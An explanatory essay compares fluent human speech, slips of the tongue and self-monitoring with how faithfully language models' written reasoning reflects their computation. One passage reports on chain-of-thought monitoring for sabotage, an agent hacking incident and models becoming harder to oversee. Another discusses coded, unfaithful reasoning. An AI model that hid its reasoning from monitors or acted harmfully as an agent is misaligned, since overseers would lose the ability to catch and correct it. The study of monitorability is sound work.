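# Fluent human speech and the faithfulness of language model reasoning

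## What does it mean for words to reflect the process behind them?

People talk at several words a second and rarely choose each word deliberately. They can usually give a reason afterwards for what they said or did, but sometimes the reason is wrong even though they sincerely believe it. Language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, raise a similar problem. Many now write out long reasoning in ordinary English before they answer, and that reasoning may not match the computation that led to the answer. Computer scientists call the degree of match *faithfulness*. Psychologists and linguists have studied related questions about human speakers for decades by examining slips of the tongue, self-correction and the mistaken explanations people give of themselves.

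### How a language model writes

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into *tokens*, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. The tokens come from a fixed list of typically 50,000 to 200,000 entries, as Barolo explains in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers outside computer science. The model replaces each token with a long row of numbers that encodes something about how people use that token.

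These rows of numbers pass through a stack of layers, from a dozen to more than a hundred in current models. In each layer, an operation called attention lets one token's numbers take in information from the tokens before it, so "bank" gets different numbers after "river" than after "deposited money at the". The numbers the network computes along the way are its *activations*. They change with every text, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers for the last token into a probability for every entry in the list. In Barolo's illustration, after "The study found that", "participants" might get 8 per cent, "women" 6 per cent and "students" 3 per cent, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens.

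The software then picks one token. Always picking the most likely one makes the text dull and repetitive, so most systems *sample*, meaning they draw a token at random, weighted by the probabilities. The software adds the new token to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Each pass produces one token, and the loop continues until the model produces a stop marker or reaches a length limit.

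Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as a formula:

*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ⊕ *M*(*S*ₖ)

Here *S*ₖ is the text after *k* steps, *M* is one run of the model, and ⊕ means "add to the end". They compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets completely every ten seconds, and in each interval they can read the board and add one word. An onlooker would see the words but none of the mental work done between them, and could easily misread a private abbreviation. The analogy needs one adjustment, because on each pass a model can use all its earlier activations, which it either recomputes from the text or stores to save effort. The person should therefore be able to redo all their past thinking at a glance. The model could still recompute everything in the stored activations from the text alone.

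Some leading models may no longer make just one pass through their layers for each token. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites press reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a "looped" design, in which the numbers go through the same layers several times before a token comes out. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. A looped model could do considerably more computation between one written token and the next.

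### Chains of thought and reasoning models

A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), it began in 2022 as a prompting trick: models did better on simple logic and maths problems when users showed them worked examples or told them to think step by step. The loop suggests why this would help. A single pass can do only a limited amount of computation, but every later pass can use the results the model has written down, so the model can spread a long problem over many passes.

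A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought without being prompted to. The first was OpenAI's o1, in 2024. Developers usually train these models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. Levy and colleagues point out that when the reward depends only on the final answer, the reasoning text only has to be useful for reaching that answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, see an advantage in this. When an ordinary model reasons aloud on request, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. They see a reasoning model's chain of thought as more of a place to work out the answer, though they too regard it as an incomplete record of the process.

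### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard account of faithfulness predates chains of thought. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses tools such as heat-maps, which highlight the input words that supposedly drove a model's decision. It distinguishes two qualities that other researchers had often conflated. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects the process behind the model's decision.

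Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations, and their decisions would improve. The tool would be useful, but its highlights would have no connection with how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need one. They also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the process loses something, so it makes more sense to ask whether the explanation is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input.

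Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, apply the distinction to language models' explanations of their own answers. They argue that training favours plausibility, because models learn from huge amounts of human writing and then from human feedback, and both push them towards explanations that people find coherent.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks the faithfulness of a chain of thought into four conditions. Its running example is finding the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. In a typical chain of thought, the model adds the squares of these sides to get 169, takes the square root to find the third side, 13 cm, and adds the three lengths to get 30 cm.

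A step lacks *causal relevance* if the model would give the same answer with that step replaced by its opposite. *Causal dependence* requires the conclusion to rest on the stated reasoning and not on something else. Barez and colleagues imagine a prompt that includes the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model might work through the root as before, then copy the false total and answer 32 cm without mentioning its source. Every step before the last would be correct, but the answer would not depend on any of them.

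*Completeness* requires the text to disclose every factor that mattered causally, but not every internal operation. *Soundness* requires the reasoning to follow proper standards, such as the rules of logic. Barez and colleagues call the four conditions jointly necessary, but they also concede that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly. If a model made an arithmetic mistake, wrote it down and answered accordingly, the text would be a faithful record of unsound reasoning. Soundness is therefore better understood as a quality of the reasoning than as a measure of how well the text matches it.

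### Three separate questions

Much of the disagreement about whether words "reflect" the process behind them comes from treating three questions as one. The first is whether the words have a *causal role*, meaning that changing them would change what follows. The second is whether they *describe* the real cause of what follows. The third is whether the speaker or model that produced them would detect an error in them. Speech researchers call this last ability *monitoring*, but AI safety researchers use that word for an outside system that reads a model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious.

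A woman trying to remember a former neighbour's surname mutters "Harris... Harrison... something to do with a colour" before she remembers "Hargreaves". The muttering probably helped, and she might not have remembered the name if she had kept quiet or been made to recite other names. But it barely describes how her memory found "Hargreaves", and she can't observe the stages that lead from an idea to a spoken word. If a friend asked how she remembered, she might confidently give a false explanation, as people often do about their own behaviour. She is still good at monitoring her guesses, and rejects "Harris" as soon as she hears it, although she couldn't say how she knew it was wrong. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that a language model's reasoning tokens may work like words mumbled to jog one's memory.

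In an illustration from Barez and colleagues, a model working on the same triangle writes that the third side is 16 cm, then a few lines later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides and correctly answers 30 cm. The 16 had no causal role in the total, which would otherwise have been 33, although the step that contained it may still have helped to set up later steps. The text also doesn't describe the real cause of the answer, because a reader who followed it line by line would not arrive at 30. It is harder to tell whether the model detected the error. A later pass may have found the mistake and corrected it. It may equally have recomputed the side, or retrieved the familiar 5-12-13 triangle from training, without comparing the result with the 16. A person who did this aloud would normally say "sorry, thirteen", but the model's text contains no correction.

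The muttering helped but did not describe the process behind it. The wrong figure for the triangle did neither, and the error did not harm the answer. When the prompt contained a false hint, the error carried through to the answer. The answer to one of the three questions is therefore a poor guide to the answers to the others. The four conditions do not cover all three questions either. Relevance and dependence concern causal role, completeness concerns description, and soundness concerns whether errors are present, but none of them covers whether anything would catch those errors.

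Readers most easily miss the gap between causal role and description. Levy and colleagues illustrate it with the Catalan numbers, a sequence where each term is computed from all the earlier ones. A program that builds the sequence step by step has to write 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 before it can produce 42. Every number on that list is needed, but the list doesn't explain how the program got 42. The program could also add ten to every number it wrote and subtract ten whenever it read the list back. It would then write 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24 and work just as well, but the list would mislead anyone who took the numbers at face value.

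*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines faithfulness by causal role. Reasoning counts as faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the chain of thought, and as unfaithful when the influence bypasses it. A coded list could meet this definition, since the information would still pass through the written numbers. How much real models use such codes is an open question. Levy and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that training on so much human language inclines models to use words in roughly their ordinary sense. If so, reasoning that plays this causal role would also describe the process behind the answer more often than the Catalan example suggests.

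### Why fluency is no guide

A fluent chain of thought reads as though someone had thought the matter through. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested how much the wording of a reasoning step reveals about its effect on the answer. They had a model finish the same solution many times from different points in its reasoning, and defined a step's importance as how much it changed the probability of reaching the original answer. In one competition geometry problem, the model first wrote that "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", and later that the error might lie in the coordinates of point A. The two remarks look interchangeable, but the first made no difference, while the second, which uncovered a wrong sign, raised the probability from about 52 to about 94 per cent.

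Other language models, given only the text, identified the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but much less accurately than the noise in the measurements would have allowed. Special training helped them considerably with solutions that ended in a wrong answer and much less with correct ones. The solutions came from fairly small models working mostly on mathematics, so the size of the shortfall may differ for the largest systems. Still, the wording evidently carries some information about a step's causal role, but not enough to determine it.

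Fluency is equally weak evidence that an explanation describes the model's reasoning accurately, because the training described by Agarwal and colleagues tends to produce convincing explanations whether or not they are accurate. Fluency doesn't rule out errors either. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found leading models making plainly illogical jumps when solving problems from the Putnam, a notoriously hard university mathematics competition. The models didn't acknowledge the jumps in the text, and their final answers could still be correct.

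### What depends on the answer

People already treat chains of thought as trustworthy. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 involving chains of thought, and estimated that 21.7 per cent based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text shows what the model computed. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 did so. The overall figure is approximate because a language model classified the papers from excerpts, but the researchers also checked the medical, legal and robotics papers by hand.

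How faithful a model's reasoning needs to be depends on what the reader is checking. A doctor who wants to know why a system suspects cancer needs the real cause, because a textbook rationale could hide that the system relied on something irrelevant in the scan. A security team watching for sabotage needs less. If a harmful plan is so complicated that the model has to write it out to carry it through, the team may catch it even in a chain of thought that omits much else, provided the wording stays readable. For that team, the written reasoning's causal role in what the model does matters more than its completeness.

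This kind of oversight matters in practice. After a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI said that its system for reading chains of thought would probably have caught the activity had it been running. But the conditions such a system relies on are weakening, as Davies and Bearman document from the developers' own disclosures. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to use for oversight than that of earlier models, and that it could complete a much wider range of tasks with no chain of thought. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon was also harder to oversee this way than its predecessors, even though its chain of thought remained legible and informative.

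## How do people speak fluently without deliberating?

A language model that works out an answer without writing down its reasoning is hard to oversee, but most human speech also comes without a record of the reasoning behind it. In fluent conversation, people produce two or three words a second, according to *A theory of lexical access in speech production* (Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer, 1999). Willem Levelt, a Dutch psychologist, built the model of speaking that most later researchers have adopted or argued with. He estimates that an educated adult draws on about 30,000 words when speaking, though the figure could be off by a factor of two (Levelt, 1993). Speakers produce 10 to 15 individual speech sounds a second, and Levelt (1996) says they normally do this without paying attention to the process.

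### From an idea to a sentence

Suppose someone looks at a drawing and says "A man is being stung by bees". In Levelt's model, the sentence starts as a *message*, which holds who is doing what to whom but has no words or word order yet. In *The ability to speak*, Levelt (1995) treats talking as intentional action and considers this first stage the least understood. The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted that the message is always complete at this stage and argued that speakers partly settle what they mean while speaking.

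The next step is *grammatical encoding*. Bock and Levelt (1994), in *Language Production*, use the term for selecting entries from the speaker's vocabulary and assembling a grammatical framework. The speaker has to choose "man" over "guy" or "victim". At this stage they select a *lemma*, an entry that carries a word's meaning and grammar but not its sound. People tend to mention humans first, so the man becomes the subject even though the bees are doing the stinging. The speaker then has to use "being stung by", and the verb has to be "is" because the subject is singular, whereas "the bees" would have required "are".

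In *phonological encoding*, the speaker retrieves the sounds of each word and groups them into syllables, working from the front of the word. These syllables can cross word boundaries. In "they will select us", the "t" of "select" joins "us" to form the syllable "tus". *Phonetic encoding* then turns the syllables into instructions for the tongue, lips and voice. In *articulation*, the only stage a listener has access to, the speaker carries out those instructions.

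Most of the timing evidence comes from experiments in which people name single pictures as fast as they can while researchers record their brain activity. *ERP topographic analyses from concept to articulation in word production studies* gives estimates from a meta-analysis, for a speaker who starts to talk about 600 milliseconds after the picture appears:

| Stage | What happens for the word "bees" | Time after the picture appears |
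|---|---|---|
| Seeing and conceptual preparation | The speaker recognises the insects and settles on the concept | 0 to about 200 ms |
| Word selection | The speaker selects the lemma | about 200 to 275 ms |
| Phonological encoding | The speaker retrieves the sounds and puts them in order | 275 to 450 ms |
| Phonetic encoding and movement | The speaker prepares the movements and starts to talk | 450 to about 600 ms |

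The figures are rough. Even young adults often need more than 600 milliseconds, and *The Time Course of Language Production as Revealed by Pattern Classification* notes that a word's length, frequency and familiarity all shift the timing. The dispute about the order of the stages is more serious. In *The Same Ultra-Rapid Parallel Brain Dynamics Underpin the Production and Perception*, Fairs, Michelas and colleagues (2021) found brain responses linked to a word's meaning and to its sounds at the same moment, as early as 75 milliseconds. If they are right, the stages overlap almost from the start, and the table can't be a strict timetable. Speakers' mistakes are better evidence that they handle words and sounds separately.

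### What slips of the tongue show

Levelt cites a count of 200,000 spoken words that contained 86 wrong word choices and 105 other slips, or about one slip per thousand words. *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* (Gauvin and Hartsuiker, 2020) mentions an estimate that people speak 16,000 words a day. That would mean about 15 slips a day, many of which speakers correct on the spot. In the early 1970s, the linguist Victoria Fromkin and the psychologist Merrill Garrett used large collections of slips to work out how people put sentences together.

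One of Garrett's speakers meant to say "he forgot it and left it behind" but said "he left it and forgot it behind". "Left" came out three words early, so the speaker must have selected it before saying the first verb. It landed where the other verb belonged, which suggests that the speaker already had a sentence frame with two places for verbs and put each verb in the wrong one. "Behind" goes with "left" but stayed at the end, so the frame didn't simply move with the verb. The speaker pronounced both verbs correctly, so the mistake happened while the speaker was arranging words, and sound encoding then ran normally on the wrong arrangement.

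Exchanges of sounds follow a different pattern. Someone who says "rack pat" for "pack rat" has selected the right words in the right order but swapped their first consonants. Garrett found that word exchanges can span some distance and mostly involve words of the same grammatical category. Sound exchanges usually happen between words close together, regardless of their grammatical category. This difference would be hard to explain if speakers prepared grammar and sound in a single operation.

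Fromkin recorded a speaker who meant to say "a current argument" but said "an arrent curgument". "An" fits "arrent" but not "current", so the speaker must have settled the article's form after the "c" had moved. The slip shows this order, which the speaker could not have noticed through introspection.

Gary Dell, an American psychologist, built a computer model that makes speech errors similar to those people make. It is a network with three layers, for features of meaning, words and speech sounds. When the speaker means "cat", features such as "animal" activate the word "cat" and, more weakly, "rat" and "dog". The word "cat" activates its own sounds, and these send some activation back up to every word that contains them. "Rat" therefore gets activation from both its meaning and the two sounds it shares with "cat". Random variation will sometimes make "rat" more active than "cat", and "rat"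 should replace "cat" more often than "dog", which shares only meaning, or "mat", which shares only sound. People do make more errors that share both meaning and sound with the intended word than chance would predict.

Levelt and his colleagues rejected the feedback from sounds to words. In their model, the chance of selecting a word in any brief interval depends on its share of the total activation:

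*P*(sheep) = *A*(sheep) / [*A*(sheep) + *A*(goat) + *A*(llama) + …]

This explains well why people take longer to name a picture of a sheep when the word "goat" is printed across it. To explain mixed errors, Levelt's group proposed that speakers check their words before saying them, and are less likely to catch "rat" than "mat" because "rat" is at least the right kind of thing. The two sides still disagree about where mixed errors come from.

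Both models are limited as evidence because their designers built in the separate steps. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) instead used LLaVA 1.6, a language model that can take pictures as input and wasn't designed with those steps. Words with related meanings compete in its output, but it has no stage that assembles speech sounds. They damaged the model by adding random noise to its weights, then had it name the same 175 pictures as 88 people with aphasia, the loss of language that often follows a stroke. If choosing words and assembling sounds are separate jobs, the pictures that are hard for the damaged model should match those for which patients choose the wrong word, but not those for which they get the sounds wrong.

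For six of the eight response types, the pictures that were hard for patients also tended to be hard for the model, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.50. The two types that Yang and colleagues had tied to sound, similar-sounding words and unrecognisable invented words, showed no significant correlation. A two-stage account predicts this pattern, but the support is moderate because the correlations leave most of the variation between pictures unexplained. One of the six matching types was also non-words that resemble the target, such as a slightly garbled "cat", which Dell's model assigns to the sound stage. Yang and colleagues had made no firm prediction about these.

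### How far ahead speakers plan

A speaker who needs 600 milliseconds to prepare a word can't wait for one word to end before preparing the next. *Syntactic flexibility and planning scope* gives an average of 4.23 syllables a second for Dutch conversation, or two to three syllables in 600 milliseconds. Planning a whole sentence first would cause long silences and overload memory. *Inter-subject variability modulates phonological advance planning in the production of adjective-noun phrases* describes the usual view that speakers plan between these extremes, and that how far ahead they plan varies with the person, the language and the pressure they are under.

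Eye movements show speakers preparing a sentence as they say it. People describing the drawing of the bees look at the man for about a second before they say "a man". They then look at the bees for about a second while they say the words between the two nouns. They can recognise the whole scene in a fraction of a second, so they are probably looking at the bees to find the word. *Decoding words during sentence production* found a similar order in electrical recordings from the brain. Classifiers trained on recordings of people naming single pictures detected the two nouns of a simple active sentence in the order in which the speaker said them.

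Speakers seem to plan words further ahead than sounds. "Left" and "forgot" were both ready although three words apart, while sound exchanges mostly involve near neighbours. Later words also leave traces on earlier ones. Upadhye and Futrell (2025), in *Back to the Future*, measured how much the rest of a sentence reveals about a word once the earlier part is known:

log [ *p*(word | earlier and later words) / *p*(word | earlier words) ]

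A word can be scored by how much more likely it becomes once the words after it are known. Many verbs could follow "It's not against the law to", but "send" becomes much more likely if the sentence continues "alligators through the mail", so its score is high. In recordings of natural speech, people shortened high-scoring words. When they substituted a wrong word, it tended to fit what they had already said but not what they went on to say. In "She poured the gin into her laptop", for instance, "gin" fits "poured" but not "laptop". This pattern suggests that the coming words were already helping to rule out candidates. But the measure is symmetrical, so it can't show whether the planned words shaped the current word or the current word shaped the rest of the sentence.

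In the 1950s and 1960s, Frieda Goldman-Eisler, a psychologist in London, studied how people plan speech by measuring their pauses when they spoke spontaneously. She found that pauses tended to come before words that other people had trouble guessing from the context. She also asked people to describe cartoons and then explain the point of them. They paused more when explaining than when describing, and less when they repeated the same account. She concluded that pauses mark the planning of something new, while smooth speech is largely habit.

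The first half of that conclusion has held up better than the second. Hesitations such as "um" occur about once every 20 words, far more often than slips, which fits the idea that people often start talking before the rest of the sentence is ready. A stretch of speech without hesitations is harder to interpret, because the speaker may be repeating a familiar phrase or preparing a new one just fast enough to avoid a gap.

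### Phrases that come ready-made

Some speech needs very little assembly. In the 1870s the English neurologist John Hughlings Jackson described patients with brain damage who could no longer put a statement together but could still swear, say "yes" or "no", or repeat one stock phrase. He concluded that they had lost *propositional* speech, the ability to use words to make new statements, and that *automatic* speech could survive without it.

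Diana Van Lancker Sidtis, an American speech scientist, extended the idea to what she calls *formulaic* language, which includes greetings, idioms, proverbs, oaths, prayers, song lyrics and lists such as the days of the week. A person with severe aphasia may count to ten or sing a familiar song, yet fail to name a cup. She and her colleagues found that people with damage to the left hemisphere, on which most people's language chiefly depends, relied on formulas more than healthy speakers did, while people with damage to the right hemisphere used fewer of them. These differences are hard to explain if people build "how do you do" and "a man is being stung by bees" in the same way.

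Estimates of how much speech is formulaic depend on what researchers count. Van Lancker Sidtis and Rallon (2004) classed about a quarter of the phrases in the screenplay of *Some Like It Hot* as formulaic. Erman and Warren (2000) estimated about 59 per cent for spoken English because they included any combination of words that native speakers conventionally prefer to an equally grammatical alternative. Even by the higher estimate, a great deal of speech is new, and people produce it at the same speed. Fluent speakers also still have to choose formulas that suit the occasion.

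### When a model settles on a rhyme

A language model writes one token at a time. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, plans ahead when it writes a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ended with "rabbit". The researchers had expected it to write word by word and deal with the rhyme only near the end.

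The researchers used a tool that breaks a model's activations down into *features*, patterns that tend to appear with a particular concept. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The researchers then suppressed both and added a feature for "green" from another poem. They tried this at each token, and it changed the final word only at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, they added a feature for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. The earlier words changed too, so that after an opening about moonlight, a line that had led up to "peaceful night" became one about a meadow's "verdant green".

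The evidence for planning here is strong because when the researchers changed the plan, the line changed too. But it doesn't show that the model plans every poem, since they found planning features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the tool missed some or the model sometimes improvises.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for planning. The model must contain a representation that causes it to produce a particular later word or idea, and that representation must also shape the words leading up to it. They tested Qwen-3, a family of open models, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first, and it can't go back and change the article as Fromkin's speaker in effect did. The largest model they analysed in detail, with 14 billion parameters,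 wrote "an" correctly more than 80 per cent of the time. The smallest models always wrote "a". Switching off the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, so the later word was influencing the earlier one.

The same models did less planning in couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. They then removed the last word from lines written with and without this change, and had the altered model finish both sets. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both, so the model had represented the rhyme early but had not built the line towards it. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that similar interventions could change the rhyme across a much wider set of 23 open models.

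A model can also hold information about a rhyme in one place and use it from another. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers that read information from activations. In the largest models of three families, the probes could predict the coming rhyme from the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations there with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, this switched up to 63 per cent of lines to the new rhyme. In the largest Qwen and Llama models it did almost nothing, because those models kept drawing on the last word of the first line. From the probes alone, all three models would have seemed to plan the rhyme at the line break.

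Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found no working plan at the line break in four much smaller models. Replacing all the activations there changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 with no replacement. In another test, adding a rhyme word's feature at the line break usually made the model open the line with that word without changing the rhyme at the end. Jacopin thinks this limits where the Anthropic result applies but does not refute it.

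Models often represent the rhyme early, but the best evidence that a model chooses a word and writes towards it still comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. None of the follow-up studies tested the most capable current models. Hanna and Ameisen found that both parts of planning improved with model size, so larger models may well plan more.

### What speakers can report

People are aware of some of their planning when they speak. Someone who wants a friend to come to a film may decide to mention the reviews first and then that it closes on Sunday, and could describe that decision if asked. But they probably couldn't say how they chose "closes" over "finishes", or when they retrieved the word's first sound.

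Speakers occasionally get stuck between two of the hidden stages and notice it. In a tip-of-the-tongue state, people are sure they know a word but can't produce it. Italian speakers stuck on the word for "pen" can often still say that it is feminine, and people sometimes know a word's first sound or number of syllables. They have selected the lemma but retrieved only part of its sound. Like the woman trying to remember "Hargreaves", they can't observe the search itself.

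Speaking "without deliberation" therefore means planning without consciously weighing the options, and mostly without being able to describe the planning afterwards. Claude's couplet likewise doesn't show that the model planned "rabbit" before writing the rest of the line. The researchers discovered this planning by altering the model's activations, and Garrett had to infer his speaker's sentence frame from two misplaced verbs.

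## How do speakers catch their own errors, and do models do anything similar?

Speakers can't observe how they retrieve a word, but they often notice when they have retrieved the wrong one. According to Gauvin and Hartsuiker, people revise about one utterance in ten in everyday speech. They revise far more often than they make errors because they also change wording that wasn't wrong, such as "a glass" to "a tall glass".

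The usual figures for how often speakers correct actual errors come from slips that the Austrian philologist Rudolf Meringer collected around 1900. His speakers corrected 70 to 80 per cent of their sound errors, such as "rack pat", but only 50 to 63 per cent of their word errors. They may have detected more errors than they corrected, since a speaker can notice a wrong word but leave it uncorrected if the listener has clearly understood. A collector may also overlook slips that nobody corrects, which would make both figures too high.

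### Interruptions that come too early

Speakers often interrupt their errors too quickly to have caught them by ear, which would be the simplest explanation. Hearing a wrong word, recognising it and stopping should take about 350 to 400 milliseconds. When researchers measured the time from the start of an error to the moment the speaker broke off, the results fell into two clusters about half a second apart, and the earlier cluster peaked at around 140 milliseconds. One of Levelt's speakers said only "v-" before switching to "horizontal", so the speaker must have started to stop before there was enough sound to reveal the error.

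People also catch errors they never say aloud. When they recite a tongue twister silently, they still report slips. So something must check the plan for a word before the speaker pronounces it. There are two main theories about how this works.

### Listening inwardly or measuring competition

Levelt's *perceptual loop theory* holds that people check their own speech with the same system they use to understand other people's. In the outer loop, they listen to their own voice. In the inner loop, the comprehension system receives the plan for a word's sounds and syllables before the speaker says it. If someone sees a cat but selects the word "dog", they could recognise "dog" through the inner loop, notice that it isn't what they meant, and stop.

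Roelofs (2020), in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, defends a version of the theory in which speakers compare production with comprehension at each level, checking the recognised word against the intended concept and the recognised sounds against those of the selected word. The theory is economical because people need a comprehension system anyway. Critics object that speakers would then hear everything twice. Roelofs replies that the inner loop carries only an abstract plan without acoustic detail, and that the comprehension system can keep inner and overt speech apart.

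In 2011, Nazbanou Nozari, Gary Dell and Myrna Schwartz proposed *conflict monitoring*, which needs no inner listening. They started from Dell's network, in which "cat", "rat" and "dog" all become active when the speaker means "cat". Usually "cat" is well ahead when the network selects a word. Errors are more likely when a rival is close behind, so the size of the lead can serve as a warning:

lead = *A*(most active word) − *A*(next most active word)

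Here *A* is activation, and a small lead means high conflict. The model measures conflict when it selects a word and again when it selects the sounds. If conflict passes a threshold at either point, the monitor treats the choice as a probable error. In simulations with one threshold, the monitor caught about half the errors and raised false alarms on fewer than 1 per cent of correct words.

Under this theory, the monitor detects close competition between words and doesn't need information about what the speaker meant. It would therefore miss a wrong word that won easily. The theory also doesn't explain how a speaker gets from detecting conflict to stopping and producing the right word, as Gauvin and Hartsuiker point out.

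### Testing the theories with noise and taboo words

James Lackner and Betty Tuller played loud noise to speakers so that they couldn't hear themselves. Detection of errors in where they formed a consonant, such as "t" for "k", fell only from 92 to 84 per cent, but detection of errors in voicing, such as "b" for "p", fell from 72 to 19 per cent. The 84 per cent doesn't prove that speakers were using an inner monitor, because they can also feel where their tongue is.

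Sieb Nooteboom and Hugo Quené later found evidence against the outer loop. If speakers make late corrections because they have heard their errors, noise should prevent many of those corrections, but in this experiment noise made no difference to how many errors speakers detected late. Speakers also sometimes fail to notice when an experimenter alters the sound so that they hear themselves say a different word.

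Researchers have used taboo words to test what happens before speech. In *The Suppression of Taboo Word Spoonerisms*, Wagner-Altendorf, Gottschlich and colleagues (2020) had 32 German speakers silently read word pairs that shared the same pattern of initial letters, as "find lion" and "feel litter" do in English. Participants then had to say aloud a pair with the initial letters reversed, such as "luck finger". The earlier pairs encouraged them to swap the initial sounds, which would produce an obscenity. Other pairs, such as "lame finger", encouraged the same swap, but the result would not be obscene.

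Participants made the swap on 0.91 per cent of the neutral pairs and 0.43 per cent of the risky ones. They apparently caught some of the obscene slips before saying them. The difference is based on only about 65 slips in total, and another study found more taboo slips than neutral ones. But earlier work by Michael Motley and colleagues supports the idea that speakers catch these slips. Their participants' skin response, a measure of emotional arousal, rose on risky pairs even when they said the right words.

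Roelofs counts these results as evidence of internal monitoring. An inner loop would explain them, because the comprehension system would recognise the obscene word. The size of one candidate's lead over another can't by itself show whether the rival is obscene or harmless. Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues suggest that a taboo word's emotional charge adds to the conflict. They did record a larger brain response on risky pairs, but the difference was reliable at only one of the six electrodes they analysed.

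Conflict theorists have also proposed that a single monitor covers speech and other actions. Acheson and Hagoort (2014), in *Twisting tongues to test for conflict-monitoring in speech production*, had Dutch speakers rapidly read nonsense sequences such as "kag yeef yag keef". The same speakers pressed buttons to show which way an arrow pointed while other arrows distracted them. Errors in both tasks produced a characteristic dip in the brain's electrical activity. If one monitor handled both tasks, people with strong conflict signals in one should tend to have them in the other, but Acheson and Hagoort found little sign of this. The brain reacts to speech errors within a fraction of a second, but the monitor behind this reaction may be specific to speech.

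### When patients lose their monitoring

According to the perceptual loop theory, people monitor their speech by comprehending it, so those who understand speech poorly should also miss their own errors. One woman with physically intact hearing had almost completely lost the ability to understand speech or other sounds, but she corrected many of her sound errors while ignoring her errors of meaning. Other patients understood speech well and could detect mistakes in someone else's, but missed their own. Gauvin and Hartsuiker argue that such cases rule out the theory.

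Roelofs disagrees. The woman could still pick out pictures whose names rhymed, so her inner loop may have survived even though she couldn't make sense of sounds from outside. Patients who catch only other people's errors may have lost the ability to compare what they said with what they meant. This defence is reasonable, but if it is right, comprehension scores can no longer test the theory very well, because good comprehension can go with poor monitoring, or the reverse.

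Studies of larger groups of patients suggest that people catch different errors in different ways. *Brain Structures and Cognitive Abilities Important for the Self-Monitoring of Speech Errors* (Mandal, Fama and colleagues, 2020) reports on 64 people with aphasia after a stroke. On average, the patients scored above 90 per cent on simple comprehension tests but detected only about 40 per cent of their own errors when naming pictures. The true detection rate may be higher, because the researchers counted only spoken signs of detection, not gestures such as a shake of the head.

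Patients' understanding of single words predicted how many errors of meaning they caught, as a comprehension-based theory would suggest. Their fluency, measured by the length of their utterances, and their scores on tests of mental control predicted how many sound errors they caught, which fits conflict-monitoring theory better. Neither theory easily explains both results.

Fluent forms of aphasia show most clearly that people can speak fluently while monitoring their speech poorly. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak easily and at length, but they use many wrong or invented words and have trouble understanding others. They tend to be less aware of their language problems than people with Broca's aphasia, who speak slowly and with effort. Some patients whose speech is full of invented words understand others well and still don't monitor themselves properly, so poor comprehension could explain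 only some cases of this lack of awareness.

In conduction aphasia, by contrast, people understand speech and hear their own word errors, so they repeatedly try to fix them, which makes their speech less smooth. Roelofs also cites a suggestion that people with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly partly because they keep repairing errors before they say them. A listener who judged by smoothness alone could therefore rank these speakers' monitoring in the wrong order. However, Mandal and colleagues found that fluency helped to predict the detection of sound errors, so fluency and monitoring are not always opposed.

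### How undecided a model is

The nearest thing in a language model to competition between words is the list of probabilities for the next token. Researchers often summarise how spread out these are with a single number, the *entropy*:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*th token, ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum runs over every token in the list. The unit is the *nat*. Suppose a model gives one token 98 per cent and another 2 per cent:

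*H* = −(0.98 ln 0.98 + 0.02 ln 0.02) ≈ 0.10 nats

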